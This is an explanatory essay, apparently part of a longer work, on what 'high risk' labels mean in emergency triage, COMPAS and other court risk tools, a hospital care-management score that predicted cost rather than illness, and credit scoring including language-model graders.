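The question about probability also contains a vague predicate, "needs emergency care". Whether a patient needs emergency care is partly a judgement about how much danger is enough, whereas whether a borrower defaults is a matter of record once the lender has defined default. If a model gives the asthma patient a 40% probability of needing emergency care, that figure may reflect uncertainty about what will happen to him, or an estimate that four in ten doctors would call his condition an emergency. The probability can therefore already include part of the judgement about where to set the cut-off. Asking about a defined event, such as whether he will need a ventilator within 24 hours, would better separate the probability from the cut-off.

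The wording of the decision is another possible source of error. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a design that gives a model the same cut-off in three forms. For example, researchers can tell the model to act above a probability of 33%, to treat misses as twice as bad as false alarms, or to accept an equivalent bet. If the model's decisions differ between versions despite the same cut-off, the wording has affected them. Researchers can also study people's cut-offs, as *A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses' thresholds* does for telephone triage, so they could compare nurses and models directly.

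### What a matching triage level establishes

Agreement on an ESI level is weak evidence of a shared meaning of "high-risk", because levels 3, 4 and 5 depend mainly on the resources a patient will need. A patient with a sprained ankle who needs only an X-ray is level 4, and a stable patient who needs blood tests and a scan is level 3, though neither is high-risk. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* cites an accuracy of 75.7% for KATE, an AI system that supports triage decisions, and 59.8% for nurses. KATE could have gained much of that advantage by predicting tests and treatments better, without applying "high-risk" any closer to the way the handbook intends.

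The line between levels 2 and 3 is more informative, but even level 2 doesn't always mean the nurse found a high-risk situation. A patient with severe pain from a kidney stone is level 2 because of the pain. To tell whether a nurse and a model gave level 2 for the same reason, a researcher would need their separate answers to the parts of decision B as well as the final levels.

Overall agreement also depends on which patients are in the test. Six models averaged 89.11% accuracy in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, but half of the 50 cases were emergencies, so a model that always recommended the emergency department would have scored 50%. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* reports that kappa for agreement between language models and human raters has ranged from 0.125 to 0.899 across models, datasets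 and methods.

If the reference levels come from hospital records, a model can also match nurses by repeating their mistakes. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research in which nurses in the Veterans Administration system gave Black patients less urgent levels than white patients. It also warns that colleagues sometimes press nurses to downgrade patients when a department is crowded. A model trained on such records would resemble the version of SmartCredit that learned from prejudiced assessors. Checking the levels against patients' later outcomes doesn't fully solve this, because level 2 patients should be treated quickly, and treatment may prevent the deterioration they were at risk of.

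## Records of court risk scores

Courts and probation departments in the United States have long used risk scores. Manuals and audits show how developers defined "high risk", and arrest data show how often people with that label were later arrested. The best-documented tool is COMPAS, which the company Northpointe (now equivant) developed in 1998. Most defendants in Broward County, Florida, answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they are booked into jail, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The software turns their answers into several scores, including one for the risk of committing another crime and one for the risk of violence.

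### "High" as a rank

COMPAS computes a raw score for each offender and compares it with the scores of a norm group, a sample of earlier offenders. According to the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), Northpointe sorts the norm group's scores from lowest to highest and splits them into ten groups of roughly equal size, called deciles. Each offender gets a score from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest), depending on which decile their raw score falls in. On the scales for recidivism and violence, 1 to 4 is "low", 5 to 7 is "medium" and 8 to 10 is "high". In one norm group, "high" risk of recidivism began just above a raw score of 0.2, on a scale that ran from about −2.8 to 1.9.

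The cut-off for "high" is a position in a ranking and doesn't correspond to a fixed probability of reoffending. Northpointe sets the bands so that about 30% of the norm group is "high risk". If everyone in the group became half as likely to reoffend and Northpointe rebuilt the bands, the share would still be about 30%. Northpointe acknowledges in the guide that the bands are only relative.

The guide also explains "high" as "above average", which is weaker than the word's ordinary meaning. A man slightly above average height isn't tall, and on Graff's theory a high risk must significantly exceed the norm. The top three bands probably meet that condition in most groups, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

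The comparison class depends on which norm group an agency selects. The 2012 version offered separate groups for men and women in each of three categories (prison or parole, jail, and probation), plus a composite group for each sex. The full composite sample contained 7,381 offenders assessed in 2004 and 2005. *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft report from Wisconsin's corrections department, shows that these offenders came from six states and that the kinds of offender differed by state. For example, New York contributed only people on probation, and Georgia only prisoners.

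In Wisconsin, people under supervision in the community tended to score lower than the composite group, and prisoners tended to score higher. The drafters recommended comparing future offenders with earlier Wisconsin ones and suggested adding some new cases to the comparison group each August. Two people with identical answers could then get different labels if they took the assessment a year apart. A "high" label might be based on a comparison with prisoners in Georgia, even if a judge takes it to mean high for the defendants she sees in court each week.

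Other COMPAS scales use words for probability, but these labels are also based on ranks. The labels for substance abuse are "unlikely", "probable" and "highly probable", and "highly probable" begins at the fifth band. An offender in the fifth band on every scale would therefore be labelled "medium" risk for recidivism but "highly probable" for substance abuse. Most readers would take "highly probable" to mean a chance well above 50%, but being in the fifth band doesn't show that the chance is that high.

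Tools also differ in how many labels they use. *Forks Over Knives* describes an Iowa case, State v. Gordon, in which a tool with three categories rated a man "high-risk" for another sexual offence and a tool with five categories rated him "average risk". A judge couldn't tell from the labels alone whether the tools had placed him at different levels of risk or had placed him at a similar level and divided the scale differently.

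### Rearrest rates behind the labels

A rank can still correspond to a predictable rate of reoffending. New York State's criminal justice agency, DCJS, compared the COMPAS scores of people on probation with their later arrests. The rearrest rate was 16.9% for people labelled low risk, 32.7% for medium and 53.8% for high. These rates are not far from the 18%, 37% and 61% that court staff attached to similar labels in the survey by McPhee and colleagues, although the staff were judging juveniles.

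New York's rearrest rates rose steadily from 9.1% in the first band to 64.1% in the tenth. If the rate rose by the same amount from each band to the next, a person with a 25% chance of rearrest would have been in the third or fourth band, which COMPAS labels "low". The first lender's software labels a 25% chance of default "high risk".

*Machine Bias* (ProPublica, 2016) compared the COMPAS risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County with the new charges they faced over the next two years. COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate for white defendants. One of the black defendants it wrongly flagged had scored 8 after she and a friend took a child's bike and scooter, and she did not reoffend. Her case alone doesn't show that the "high risk" label was wrong, because nearly half of the people given that label in New York weren't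 rearrested either.

ProPublica counted both "medium" and "high" scores as predictions of reoffending. This choice greatly affects the error rates. For example, if 1,000 people on probation were spread evenly over the ten bands, 400 would be low risk, 300 medium and 300 high. At New York's rates, police would later rearrest about 327 of the 1,000.

| | Only "high" counts as a flag | "Medium" and "high" both count |
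|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 300 | 600 |
| Share of people not rearrested whom the tool wrongly flagged | 21% | 51% |
| Share of people rearrested whom the tool missed | 51% | 21% |
| Share of flagged people whom police rearrested | 54% | 43% |

The scores and the arrests are identical in both columns. Which column is relevant depends on how courts treat a "medium" score. If a medium score leads to closer supervision or higher bail, it affects people who would not have reoffended, and ProPublica was right to count it. If judges treat medium like low, counting it overstates how many people the tool flags in practice.

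Counting only "high" scores doesn't remove the racial gap. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) used ProPublica's data to examine the "high risk" flag for violence. Among defendants with no violent rearrest, the tool had flagged 4.9% of white defendants and 14.2% of black defendants. The rate for black defendants was 2.9 times the rate for white defendants, a larger ratio than in ProPublica's main finding, though that finding used a different outcome.

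Northpointe disputed the charge of bias and defended COMPAS as having "predictive parity", which means that a label is right about equally often for each group. Both sides could be correct about their own measure. For example, a tool might assess two groups of 1,000 people each, in which 500 and 300 people reoffend. It labels 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second "high risk", and 60% of the labelled people in each group reoffend. The label is equally reliable for both groups, but the tool wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in the first group who don't reoffend (40%) and 80 of the 700 in the second (11%). Pollanen credits Alexandra Chouldechova with proving that, unless prediction is perfect, a classifier can't equalise both measures when the groups' base rates differ.

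The 60% is the relevant figure for a judge asking what probability the label conveys, while the 40% and the 11% matter more to a defendant who isn't going to reoffend.

### Rare violence

The share of labelled people in whom the outcome then occurs is called the positive predictive value. It depends partly on the base rate, so a label that is usually right about one outcome can be usually wrong about a rarer one. The other ingredient is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the tool is to flag someone who will go on to have the outcome than someone who won't. Pollanen uses a standard formula to combine them:

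positive predictive value = 1 / (1 + [(1 − base rate) / base rate] / likelihood ratio)

In most jurisdictions, 2% to 5% of defendants released before trial are arrested for a violent felony. With a base rate of 3%, the odds against such an arrest are 0.97/0.03, or about 32.3 to 1. Dividing 32.3 by a likelihood ratio of 4 gives 8.1, so the positive predictive value is 1/(1 + 8.1), or 11%.

Counting people makes the same result easier to see. Of 1,000 defendants, 30 would be arrested for violence and 970 would not. A tool that flags 40% of the 30 and 10% of the 970 has a likelihood ratio of 4. It flags 12 people who would be arrested for violence and 97 who wouldn't, so 11% of the 109 people it flags would be arrested for violence.

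At a base rate of 3%, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 32 for half of the flags to be right. Pollanen estimates that current tools achieve between 2 and 6. In Broward County, COMPAS had a likelihood ratio of 4.3, and 47% of the people it rated "high risk" for violence had a violent rearrest. That result was comparatively good because the base rate was 17.3%, under a broader definition of violence than pretrial studies usually use. With the same likelihood ratio and a base rate of 3%, the people flagged would still be rated "high risk", but 12% of them would have a violent rearrest.

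Court staff in the earlier survey estimated that a "high risk" youth had a 43% chance of committing a violent crime, about four times Pollanen's 11%. The base rate for juveniles may differ, but with a likelihood ratio of 4, the staff's estimate would be correct only if about 16% of the whole group went on to commit violent crimes.

Pollanen describes a flag with a positive predictive value of 11% as wrong most of the time. This treats "high risk" as a prediction that the person will be violent. If the phrase means only that the risk is high, a peaceful outcome doesn't make it false, just as an applicant who repays may still have been a risky borrower. Whether the flag is correct then depends on whether 11% is high. By the formula used for the lender, 11% justifies detention if a missed violent crime is more than about eight times as bad as detaining someone unnecessarily.

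People disagree about that ratio. Pollanen cites a cost-benefit analysis in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson concluded that detention requires a risk substantially above 50%. Pollanen takes a benchmark of 50% from the legal standard "more likely than not", but offers it as an analogy rather than a rule that courts must follow. On any of these views, a judge who reads "high risk" as 43% when the true figure is 11% lacks information she needs to decide whether to detain someone.

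Arrest records may understate how common violence is. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) points out that the data for one COMPAS pretrial scale may have missed felonies that unsupervised defendants committed outside Kent County. Judges also detain some of the most dangerous defendants, and nobody can observe what those defendants would have done if released. Pollanen replies that even if the true base rate were 6%, a tool would need a likelihood ratio of about 16 for half its flags to be right.

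Unequal policing can also make the same label correspond to different probabilities. Pollanen imagines two groups, in each of which 3% of people will be violent, and a tool that counts ten risk factors of the kind found in police records. Each factor appears in the records of 15% of the peaceful people in the first group and 35% of those in the second, because police watch the second group more closely. With the same cut-off for both groups, 64% of the people labelled "high risk" in the first group will be violent, compared with 11% in the second. The example assumes that violent people in both groups have similar records. When Pollanen relaxed this assumption, the gap narrowed from about sixfold to fivefold.

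Better calibration wouldn't solve these problems. It could make misleading numbers accurate, but if it kept people in the same order, a cut-off at any given point in that order would separate violent people from peaceful ones no better than before. Raising the cut-off can help, because people at the top of the ranking are usually riskier than those just below. But Pollanen calculates that with a widely used pretrial tool and a base rate of 3%, a cut-off high enough for more than 50% of flagged defendants to be violent would miss most of the violent defendants.

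### When a ranking is enough

A defender of COMPAS can reply that many decisions need only a ranking. Suppose the probation department with 1,000 people has enough staff to supervise 300 closely. If it chose 300 at random, it would include about 98 of the 327 people whom police later rearrest, compared with 161 if it chose the 300 labelled "high risk". The department can benefit from this without knowing anyone's exact chance of rearrest, and Northpointe recommends in its guide that probation staff use the scores to sort their caseloads.

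Ranking defendants also remains useful when the outcome is rare. In the example with 1,000 defendants and 30 violent arrests, 11% of the flagged defendants would be arrested for violence, compared with 2% of the others.

Researchers usually measure how well a tool ranks people by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. DCJS reported an AUC of 0.71 for COMPAS, and Northpointe describes values from 0.70 to 0.75 as "moderate to strong" accuracy. AUC doesn't change when reoffending becomes rarer, but the share of flagged people who reoffend, called the positive predictive value, does. Pollanen estimates that for a tool with an AUC of 0.70, this value would be about 70% if half the group reoffended and about 10% if only 3% did. A court that is told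 only that a tool has moderate to strong accuracy therefore can't work out what its "high risk" label means.

The reply works less well for detention. A judge deciding whether to jail a defendant has no fixed number of places to fill, and that defendant's own likelihood of violence matters even if other defendants are less likely to be violent. Pollanen accepts that the argument against "high risk" labels in detention decisions doesn't rule out using predictions for planning or for help that restricts nobody's freedom. For detention, Pollanen proposes printing a warning beside the flag that states, among other things, that the flag is correct about one time in nine.

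### Naming the outcome and hiding the label

*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) describes the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for pretrial decisions. The tool gives a defendant one score from 1 to 6 for failing to appear in court, another for being arrested on a new charge, and a yes-or-no flag for a high risk of violent arrest. Each jurisdiction uses its own table to convert these results into a recommendation, such as release with monitoring, so two counties with different policies or resources can recommend different conditions for the same scores. The description of the defendant is separate from the rule for acting on it, whereas the first lender's "high risk" label combines the two.

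California's Static Risk Assessment, which the state's prison system uses, has separate "high risk" categories for drug, property and violent offences, so a reader is less likely to mistake a persistent thief for someone likely to attack people. The categories don't show how high the risk is or which group the person is being compared with. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites regulations in California and Pennsylvania that list the permitted risk factors, such as age, sex and previous convictions. A defendant can learn from these lists which facts count, but not what probability "high risk" stands for.

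The outcome, cut-off and label of Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument all changed before judges began using it in July 2020. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes how the instrument adds points for facts such as age, gender and previous convictions. People under 21 get five points for age, and people over 49 get none. The state's Sentencing Commission divides the 0-to-18 scale into low, typical and high risk.

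The tool's stated purpose is to estimate the risk that someone will "reoffend and be a threat to society". It predicts whether they will be convicted again within three years of leaving prison, possibly for a crime that few people would call a threat to society. The Commission originally used rearrest, but switched after critics argued that arrests are a poor guide to crime and partly reflect racial profiling. Under the original definition, a "high risk" label would have referred to rearrest rather than reconviction.

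In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University audited the tool for the Commission. They advised discarding the high-risk category because of its low accuracy. They also recommended raising the category's cut-off, removing gender, and leaving out a separate scale for violent crime that produced too many false positives. The Commission kept the category but raised its cut-off and left out the violence scale. A higher cut-off usually makes a label right more often. In the New York figures, the share of flagged people who were rearrested rises from 43% to 54% when only "high" counts as flagged.

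The final form prints "Additional Information" for people at low or high risk and "NA" for everyone else, without showing judges the category. The phrase "Additional Information" is meant to prompt judges to order a fuller report on people who might suit an alternative sentence. But one judge told Pruss that, because people know the phrase comes from a risk tool, it could raise concern about how dangerous a defendant is. A judge who reacted that way to a low-risk defendant would draw the opposite conclusion from the one the score supports.

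### How judges use the scores

Most of the judges Pruss interviewed ignored the Pennsylvania tool. Only two of the fifteen consulted it regularly, and neither could remember it changing a decision about whether to order a report. The most common explanation was that it wasn't useful because judges already had settled habits about ordering reports. Many didn't know where it appeared on the sentencing form, or believed it showed them a risk score. One said it would be better if the form used the words high, moderate or low.

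These fifteen were among the 86 judges Pruss approached, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in risk tools than their colleagues. The Commission's own data support the same conclusion, because judges did not change how often they ordered reports after the tool arrived.

Judges in Virginia report paying more attention to a tool that identifies low-risk drug and property offenders. In a survey that 85 of the state's 161 circuit judges answered, about half said they always or almost always considered the result, and about a third said they usually did. Yet in 2016 sentencing data, the share of offenders rated low risk who received an alternative to the prison or jail term recommended by the guidelines ranged from 7% to 85%, depending on the judge. This variation may reflect a shortage of treatment programmes rather than different understandings of "low risk". Most of the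 judges surveyed said their area had too few programmes, so a judge could agree that someone was low risk and still have nowhere suitable to send him.

Yacoby and colleagues observed judges' reasoning more directly by asking eight judges who regularly used the Public Safety Assessment to think aloud as they decided invented cases. After each initial decision, they showed the judge how changing one fact, such as removing one conviction, would have changed the recommendation. From this, a judge can tell when a defendant is close to a cut-off.

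The judges first took the altered facts to be real. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, saying that they had to decide about the actual defendant. Even after the researchers explained how to use the information, the judges didn't consider what it implied about how easily the recommendation could change. The sample was only eight judges, but their reactions were very consistent and suggest that showing judges how close a case is to the line may not make them treat it as borderline.

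Court records rarely include the probability a judge took a risk label to mean. Suppose a judge releases a defendant whom COMPAS rates "high risk". She may think the phrase means a 15% chance of another crime, or she may think it means 60% but consider jail worse than that risk. She may also have distrusted the score or never looked at it. The court file would contain the same label and the same decision in each case.

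## Records of credit scores and health-programme scores

Many American hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use scores to choose patients. In the best-documented case, the score predicted how much a patient's care would cost, but a doctor who sees "high-risk" beside a patient's name will probably take it to mean that the patient is likely to become seriously ill. Credit labels can mislead in a similar way, because some people whom lenders count as defaulters eventually repay everything.

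### A health score that predicted cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial score used at a large academic hospital. They had records from 2013 to 2015 for insured patients, 6,079 who identified as Black and 43,539 whom they classed as white. The software calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th, so "high-risk" referred to a patient's rank, as it does in COMPAS.

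The researchers also had the patients' later bills, diagnoses and test results, so they could compare Black and white patients with the same score.

| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

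The Black patients were considerably sicker than the white patients, though their costs were nearly equal. The developer had trained the software to predict total medical spending, and it did this about equally well for both groups. But Black patients' care cost on average $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so even a perfect prediction of cost would have understated how ill the Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in cost, such as difficulty getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of doctors, and discrimination.

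A count of chronic illnesses may miss some illness, because people who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed. The test results help make up for these missed diagnoses. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse results for kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new scores in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each score. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

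| Outcome the score predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled when the target changed from total costs to illness. A developer who checked only accuracy might have missed this difference and considered the three scores interchangeable. Because sick patients tend to be expensive, each score was also reasonably good at finding patients with the outcomes that the other two were trained to predict.

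In their abstract, Obermeyer and colleagues give a larger estimate, that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. They simulated this by replacing healthier white patients above the line with sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both groups at the line were equally ill. The simulation relied on illnesses that the patients turned out to have, which could not be known when the scores were calculated. It also never replaced a white patient with a sicker white one. The 26.7% in the table is probably a better guide to what a new target would achieve in practice.

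### When cost is a reasonable target

The software came from Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. In Morse's trade-press report *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, Optum notes that the researchers confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost". Optum called their conclusions misleading because hospitals were supposed to combine the score with other information, above all the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

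Obermeyer and colleagues say cost is a reasonable choice up to a point. Care programmes exist partly to save money, and the patients with the largest future bills may have the most to gain from them. Insurers also record costs well, whereas health has no single precise measure. If a health plan only wants to forecast next year's spending, cost is the quantity it needs to predict rather than a substitute for health.

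Past spending can mislead even when a risk score is used to set payments. Massachusetts uses a risk model to set what its Medicaid programme pays primary care practices. *Supporting Primary Care for Medically and Socially Complex Patients* examines these payments by racial group, because a model trained on data from unequal care could underpay practices that treat minority patients.

Total cost is harder to justify as a target when a hospital is choosing patients. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost therefore fits the financial goal better than total cost. The top group chosen by the score trained on avoidable costs accounted for 21.5% of those costs, compared with 18.7% for the score trained on total cost, and it also contained more Black patients. A hospital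 that cared only about saving money would have had a reason to switch to avoidable cost.

The hospital's records also allow a check on Optum's point about doctors. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. Doctors' knowledge of their patients therefore did little to correct the score, at least in this hospital.

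Illness is also a proxy for how much the programme would help a patient, which is what the hospital wants to know. Both kinds of score assume that the patients in greatest need would benefit most, but some very ill patients may gain little from extra appointments, while someone with early diabetes could gain a great deal.

### Changes since the study

After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, without changing the inputs or training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the manufacturer planned to build a better target into a later version.

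New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Another company, Milliman, applied the study's definition of bias to its own products. Its *Testing MARA models racial bias* (2020) reports no sign of bias in two models that predict from diagnoses, although Milliman has an obvious interest in that result. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs.

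Later research suggests that the check doesn't need millions of records. With a sample of 1,024 patients, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* found a difference between high-risk Black and white patients when the target was cost but not when it was chronic illness. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the same case to study the choice of inputs. An input can predict spending without predicting illness. For example, patients who live near a clinic may spend more on care than equally sick patients who live far away, so adding distance as an input could improve a cost forecast but make the score worse at identifying sick patients.

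The federal rule *45 CFR 92.210* (2024) requires health organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from their use. The hospital's score left out race but used age and sex, so the rule would apply to it. A score built only on past bills could have the same fault and not be covered, because the rule identifies tools by their inputs and the fault was in what the score was trained to predict.

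Enforcement is also uncertain. The American College of Radiology reported that staff changes and new priorities had made the government's intentions less clear. A court later struck down parts of the wider rule that concerned the definition of sex discrimination, but Hylant's *Key Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Provisions Permanently Vacated Following Court Rulings* (2026) describes the other requirements as intact.

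### What lenders count as default

Default sounds like a plain fact about a borrower, but it has a technical definition. European banking law defines it for the rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses. FMA's *Default*, a page from Austria's financial regulator, gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The bank considers that the borrower is unlikely to pay in full unless the bank takes action such as selling the property that secures the loan.
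- The borrower is more than 90 days late on a material debt to the bank.

Someone who is 95 days late and then pays everything with interest has therefore defaulted. So has a homeowner who can't pay but whose house is worth more than the debt, even if the bank loses nothing by selling it.

Suppose 100 loan applicants each have a 25% chance of default by this definition, and 10 of the 25 who default later catch up. If every default cost $4,000, as the first lender's 20% cut-off assumes, lending to the group would lose $25,000. But if the 10 who catch up bring in the usual $1,000 each, the lender makes $85,000 on 85 borrowers and loses $60,000 on 15, for a profit of $25,000. The score is correct about default as the law defines it, but a lender that rejected these applicants as "high risk" would turn away a profitable group, because the cut-off was set for defaults that cost $4,000.

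The definition also contains vague words. Nobody has fixed the point at which repayment becomes "unlikely", so bank staff have to judge. Some outcomes in a training file may therefore be earlier judgements, and a score trained on them resembles both the version of SmartCredit that learned from human assessors and the one that learned from defaults.

The 90-day limit has varied too. One version of the law, in *Part Three Capital Requirements*, let regulators use 180 days for loans secured on homes, so a mortgage payment 120 days late could be a default under one regulator but not another. The European Banking Authority anticipated such mixed records in its *Guidelines on default definition* (2016), and told banks that use their own risk models to keep checking their margin for error until they had enough data under a single definition.

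### From a score to a named band

A lender produces labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" by choosing two or more cut-offs and naming the resulting ranges. For example, it might call an applicant low risk below a 10% chance of default, medium risk from 10% to 20%, and high risk above 20%. Applicants with the same label can still differ in risk. If the high-risk band contains 600 applicants at 25% and 400 at 40%, its overall default rate is 31%. A loan officer who applies that figure to each applicant in the band will overestimate the risk for most of them.

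A lender can also define bands without calculating a probability. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) contains a simple rule of this sort, written for an experiment. It uses missed payments and the debt-to-income ratio, which is usually the share of a person's income that goes on debt payments:

| Label | Debt-to-income ratio | | Missed payments |
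|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Below 30% | and | None |
| Medium risk | 30% to 50% | or | One |
| High risk | Above 50% | or | Two or more |

The rule doesn't specify an outcome or a chance of default, so our applicant's 25% doesn't determine his label. It also puts some people in two bands. A borrower with a ratio of 40% and two missed payments is medium risk by the ratio and high risk by the payments. Most readers will assume that the worse label applies, but software has to be programmed to apply it.

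In the experiment, a language model received the rule along with a borrower's details. The researchers varied the wording and randomness settings and compared the model's labels with the correct answer, "medium". This tests whether a model can follow a definition in its instructions, but not how it would apply "high risk" without one, since the two could differ.

### The missing outcomes of refused applicants

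A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Under the FDIC's procedure, modellers guess how a sample of refused applicants would have behaved, and a wrong guess can change what the score measures.

In the following invented example, loan officers at a bank phoned the landlord of every applicant who rented. They lent only to tenants with good references, but they didn't record the calls. The last two columns include what would have happened to the people they refused, which the bank can't see.

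| Invented figures | Accepted | Accepted who defaulted | Refused | Refused who would have defaulted | Default rate among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 100 | 10 (10%) | 300 | 90 (30%) | 25% |
| Owners | 500 | 60 (12%) | 100 | 24 (24%) | 14% |

The bank now trains a score on its past loans. The files show who rented but not who had a good reference, so the score rates renters at 10% and owners at 12%. If the applicant rents and the bank knows nothing else about him, his chance of default is 25%, but the score puts it at 10% and the software doesn't label him high risk. The score tracks the chance of default among people who would have passed the officers' check. If the bank stops making the calls and accepts all renters, their default rate will rise from 10% to 25%, even though the score was perfectly calibrated on the old loans.

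The distortion arises because the officers used information that was not in the files. If they had relied only on recorded facts, accepted and refused applicants with identical files would have defaulted at about the same rate. The score would be reliable for every kind of applicant the bank had accepted often enough, but there would be no evidence about kinds the bank had always refused.

The estimated default rate for all renters depends heavily on what the bank assumes about the 300 it refused. The rate is 2.5% if none of them would have defaulted and 77.5% if all of them would have. The bank could get better evidence by lending to 50 of them at random. It should expect to lose $4,000 on each of about 15 defaults and earn $1,000 on each of the other 35 loans, for a net loss of about $25,000. Even then, its estimate of the refused renters' default rate could easily be wrong by 13 percentage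 points in either direction.

The hospital study largely avoided this problem because the hospital recorded patients' illnesses whether or not they entered the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues also checked whether the programme itself had made patients healthier, which would have distorted the comparison, and ruled out a large effect.

### Language models that grade borrowers

A general-purpose language model can grade a borrower without learning from any lender's past loans. *JevRisk* (2026) describes a system that asks a language model called Jev questions about each applicant and turns the answers into a score. The paper tests whether the score ranks applicants by payment difficulties, defined as paying one of the first instalments later than a fixed limit allowed.

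On loans from Home Credit, JevRisk did better than three conventional models trained on 100 or 300 past loans. With more data, the conventional models overtook it. In one comparison, one of them, TabPFN, needed 10,000 loans, and the other two needed all 262,992. A language model may therefore be most useful to a new lender with few records. JevRisk's ranking of the loans was still rough. A variant scored 0.622, close to the main version's score. If that figure is an AUC, it is well below the 0.71 that DCJS reported for COMPAS.

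Jev gave one applicant in the test a probability of 0.52 for difficulty repaying and 0.36 on a question about occupation. It gave another applicant 0.20 and 0.05. Their final scores, 0.187 and 0.010, equal the product of each applicant's two probabilities. Such scores can rank people usefully, but a loan officer who read 0.187 as a chance of default and applied a 20% cut-off would accept someone to whom Jev gave a 52% chance of difficulty repaying.

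*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) used loans labelled "Fully Paid" or "Charged Off" (written off as a loss). The researchers asked several language models for the probability that each loan would be fully repaid, and compared their predictions with those of LightGBM, a conventional machine-learning program. They also asked the models whether each kind of information, taken by itself, would help or harm an application. A model's answer may not match how that information affects its predictions, so a bank should check the predictions directly.

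Only accepted applicants can pay off a loan or fall behind on one, so tests of this kind also leave out refused applicants. In the invented example, a language model that rated every renter at 25% and every owner at 14% would be exactly right for applicants as a whole. On the bank's past loans, it would seem to overestimate the risk from renters, and it would rank them as riskier than owners even though the accepted renters had defaulted slightly less often. The bank might therefore reject it in favour of a less accurate model.

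Other systems take in more information. *LendNova* (2026) works from raw credit records, so nobody has to choose the relevant facts in advance. This may improve predictions, but it also means the grade can depend on more properties, which a bank will find harder to list in full. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (2025), a review of 60 studies, calls for more work on reproducibility, fairness and standard methods of assessment. Comparisons with repayment records don't show whether an experienced loan officer would have given the same grades.

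### Cases in which two properties come apart

The method behind the hospital study can help with any score that might be following either of two properties. The researcher looks for cases that have one property without the other and checks how the score treats them. Cases with both properties or neither are no help. Take the town where all the renters and none of the owners were likely to default:

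| Applicant | If the score follows default | If the score follows renting |
|---|---|---|
| Rents, likely to default | High | High |
| Owns, likely to default | High | Low |
| Rents, unlikely to default | Low | High |
| Owns, unlikely to default | Low | Low |

The two theories predict the same scores for everyone in the town's old records, which contain only risky renters and safe owners. The well-paid tenants who arrive later are the first people whose scores could help decide between the theories.

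Real scores often vary to some extent with both renting and the chance of default. Suppose a score averages 0.08 for safe owners, 0.18 for safe renters and 0.30 for risky owners. Renting alone adds 0.10, and a high chance of default alone adds 0.22, about twice as much. The researcher has to compare groups of borrowers, since one person's repayment doesn't show that the person was safe.

In the hospital study, the two properties were cost and illness. Race was useful because it identified patients whose costs did not match how ill they were, and the score followed cost. Even so, "high-risk" could have referred to high cost, in which case it was usually right, or to serious illness, as the programme's purpose suggests, in which case it was wrong about many Black patients.

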